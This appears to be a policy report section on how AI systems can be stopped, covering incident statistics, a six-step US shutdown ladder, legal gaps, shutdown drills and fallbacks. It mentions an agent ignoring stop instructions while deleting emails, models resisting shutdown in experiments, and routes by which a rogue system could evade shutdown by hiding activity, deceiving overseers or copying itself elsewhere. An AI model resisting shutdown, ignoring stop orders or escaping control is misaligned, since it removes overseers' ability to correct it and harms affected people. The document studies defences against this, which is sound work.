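Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut a system off in 34. The other 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch.

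Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems, and found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

A system may keep running because nobody has the authority to stop it. Critics documented errors and racial skew in COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In other cases, the technology needed to stop a system in time doesn't exist. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver, and no system yet existed that could have detected the lorry in time.

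The pattern differs for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. The table combines Perez's figures, and the column for unused stops is calculated by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Available stop not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
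| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents involving them, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of agentic systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

Perez emphasises that agentic systems without a stop usually lacked the technology for one. But in 47 of the 82 unstopped agentic incidents (57%), a stop was available and nobody used it, so building more switches would not have helped in those cases.

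A company may have good commercial reasons not to use a kill switch, since shutting a system down costs money and may help a competitor. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, who says that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial.

A running system is easier to stop in time when the person watching it is also the one it would harm. Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI agents behave as intended, saw an agent deleting her emails in bulk. According to Fortune (2026), it ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she cut it off. Instructions are therefore not a reliable way to stop an agent, since it may ignore them.

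### How far to trust the incident figures

The 80% figure probably overstates how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. The database also consists mostly of deepfakes, misinformation, biased decisions and similar harms. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and many of those involved cars. Of the 30 agentic cases where the technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents. The database is therefore weak evidence about stopping a frontier model that runs on thousands of servers. Perez's data also end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

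The two coding models agreed on what stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements under fixed rules. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed and changed the coding in five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. The models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it, so the table's rows are less certain than its totals.

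The split between missing authority and missing technology depends partly on one coding rule. Perez coded deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that no filter can reliably catch such content would code many of these cases as missing technology. The finding that most systems kept running depends less on such choices. When Perez resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share with no stop rose to about 86%.

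### Six ways to stop a system in the United States

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines whether cutting the electricity would let US authorities stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It uses the definition of loss of control from a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

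Cutting the power is the last of six steps, which Colgan and colleagues arrange as a ladder.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has access that nobody knows about |
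| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Many private companies must act, and missing one connection leaves a way out |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

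The early steps are usually better because they are quicker and affect fewer people. A developer can shut down one model, while a utility that disconnects a building cuts off everyone who rents computers there.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the government needed to cut an AI system's power tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Nobody wrote them for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

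The government has some emergency powers over data centres' electricity, but these are meant to free up power for other customers while the computers keep running. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, according to Fortune (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports similar orders for heat waves.

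Backup power also makes a full disconnection less effective. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Officials would need the operator's help to stop the generators, but if the operator were willing to help, officials would not have needed to cut the power.

A large disconnection could also disrupt the grid. Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that reliability rules need updating after Virginia's grid suddenly lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand. An official trying to stop an AI system at several sites would have to coordinate with grid operators, which takes more time.

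The six steps can also fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or interfere with the computers they would use to carry it out. As with layers of testing, such a shared fault means the six steps protect much less than they appear to.

The Brown report is mainly about a moderately dangerous system. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The June order against Anthropic suggests that officials can stretch an existing law within hours when they want to. But the order worked because the company complied, and the Brown report is about cases where nobody with a shutdown control is willing or able to use it.

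### When the developer has no switch

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased data-centre capacity. The licence limits what the firm can build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

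Suppose a developer called Calloway makes a model called Alder, and a firm runs a fine-tuned version of it as an agent on the firm's own computers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover the fine-tuned version by default, but Calloway couldn't obey because it has no way to switch off those computers. Even if Calloway withdrew Alder from all its own customers, at great cost, the agent would keep running.

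The firm could probably stop the agent quickly if it believed the warning. But its records look normal, and the agent may be earning it money. The data centre could switch off the leased machines but might worry about breaking its contract with a customer. If both hesitate, the authorities have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route when private firms don't act voluntarily.

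A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every such licence to include a way to stop the model remotely. But a customer that handles secrets might refuse to let an outside company connect to its system, and a criminal who took over this mechanism could stop the model for legitimate users.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A model is harder still to stop once its weights are published, because anyone may have a copy. An authority could order websites to remove the files, which would slow further downloads. However, none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey is addressed to the sites that distribute models. The authority could also order known users to delete their copies, but it would struggle to check that they had. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models built from its users' photographs, Perez notes, the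 order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied.

Copies of open-weight models may be nearly as capable as the model the authority wants to stop, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. Stolen weights create the same problem for closed models, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen security around those weights.

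Finding the copies is difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Suppose Calloway trained Alder on 10,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt, and that one copy can run on 16 of them. Training then needs 10 megawatts, which a utility would notice, while the copy needs 16 kilowatts and would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre. These numbers are invented, but Colgan and colleagues also argue that the places that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

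A few such copies might be manageable if somebody knew where they were. Vermeer told Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", since it can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible. In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Colgan and colleagues also accept that pulling the plug probably won't work if a system can move to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

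### Rehearsing a shutdown

Because so many people may have to act, they need to know their roles before an emergency. Vermeer's paper recommends coordination and planning in advance, and warns that action by one party at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. Perez wants an interruption plan in place before a system goes into use, and wants it to bind every company whose help would be needed to stop the system.

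Governments have started to treat this as an emergency-planning problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This listing is only a first step and doesn't show that anyone has practised stopping a model.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and make a recommendation to the President. This kind of exercise can reveal disagreements about who should act, but not whether data centre staff would answer the phone or how long the last copy of a model would keep running.

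A technical drill could measure how quickly a running system can be stopped. Calloway might pick a quiet night, shut down every copy of Alder it controls, and time the shutdown. Outside inspectors would then look for copies that Calloway had missed. A drill might have helped OpenAI, which was slow to find every version of its prototype after the Hugging Face attack.

With a turnover of $5 billion a year, Calloway earns about $570,000 an hour. A four-hour shutdown once a year would therefore cost it at most

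4 × $570,000 ≈ $2.3 million,

or about 0.05% of its turnover. Its customers would lose something too, but they could prepare if they knew the date. The company could also rehearse on one region at a time, although this wouldn't test whether the regions could all stop together.

Some frontier models have resisted shutdown in controlled experiments, so a successful drill with a cooperative model doesn't prove that the same procedure would work in an emergency. Drills should also include people who try to make them fail, for example by giving staff false monitoring data. Staff who practise only easy drills may become overconfident.

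### Authority over the infrastructure

Perez proposes a legal power over the companies that an AI system relies on, such as those that rent out computing, host models or carry an agent's requests to other services. In the Brown example, an agency could then order the data centre to switch off the leased machines without waiting for Calloway, the firm or a court. The order would have to limit disruption to other customers and identify the activity to stop. It would also give reasons, set conditions for restarting the system, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it.

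Without the power to compel companies to act, authorities depend on goodwill. When the Conficker computer worm spread from November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation might be enough when every company wants the same result, but a data centre asked to cut off a large customer has a reason to refuse.

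Authority over infrastructure would also be easier to abuse. A data centre has less reason than Calloway to fight an order against Alder, so an official with a grudge might prefer to send the order there. Quick review would help. The AI Kill Switch Act would send orders to the companies operating the technology, let them ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and require a decision within five days. The order would stay in force during the review, so a company with a good case could still lose several days' revenue.

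A criminal could also send a fake emergency command, and if dozens of companies must obey such commands, the criminal has dozens of places to try. Perez therefore wants each command to carry proof of who issued it and of their authority to issue it. The agent must have no part in checking this proof. These checks will slow the response a little, but without them the emergency system could become a way to attack hospitals and banks.

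Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop if it didn't arrive. The authorities could then stop a system by withholding the signal, even if its operator refused to act. But a technical fault at the authority could also stop every chip within a minute, and the scheme would not cover existing chips that lack the feature.

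AI companies are also trying to make shutdowns faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This could prevent delays like the one in July, when staff discussed an alert before acting. However, an automatic monitor that checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would make 100 mistakes a day. That may be tolerable if each mistake stops one task, but not if each stops Alder worldwide. A person probably still needs to approve large shutdowns, at least until the monitors are much more accurate.

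### Keeping essential services running

Even a quick and accurate shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. The wholesaler that uses Alder to pay invoices could do the work by hand for a few days, but a hospital that uses it to prioritise emergency patients might not have enough trained staff to take over. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a compulsory switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. That seems exaggerated for today's models, but the objection will become stronger as more services rely on AI models.

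Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. US rules already require many of these organisations to plan for emergencies and computer failures, but Perez finds that none requires them to be able to work without AI. The authority ordering the shutdown should have its own fallback, since its staff might be using the same model to manage the emergency.

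Other fallbacks would limit the damage an agent can do before anyone stops it. A bank could hold large transfers for a few hours, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable and store essential records where the agent can't reach them. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes a manual stop that anyone nearby can use. These measures would slow service and require extra equipment, so Perez would impose delays only on actions that could do enough harm to justify them.

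Fallbacks are especially important for systems that nobody can stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, it calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of the world, which would make such investment useful even if no single disaster occurs.

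The main expense of a fallback is keeping people in practice. A hospital has to train staff in a procedure they hardly ever use, and pay for enough of them to be available. If it had replaced those staff with AI to save money, keeping the fallback would use up some of the savings. So a hospital might neglect the fallback if the law doesn't require it, especially if its competitors do the same.

Fallbacks also make it easier to justify a shutdown on imperfect evidence, because they lower the cost of a suspension in the earlier decision rule. Suppose suspending Alder would avert a $10 billion loss if Alder is dangerous, but would cost $4 billion because hospitals and banks have no substitute. The authority then needs to be more than 40% sure that Alder is dangerous. If fallbacks reduce the cost to $1.5 billion, the threshold falls to 15%.

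A flag from the weak test described earlier meant a 24% chance that a model was dangerous. Without fallbacks, the authority should leave the flagged model running. With them, it should suspend the model, for an expected gain of

0.24 × $10 billion − $1.5 billion = $0.9 billion.

With these invented figures, fallbacks that cost less than $900 million would pay for themselves the first time the test flagged a model.
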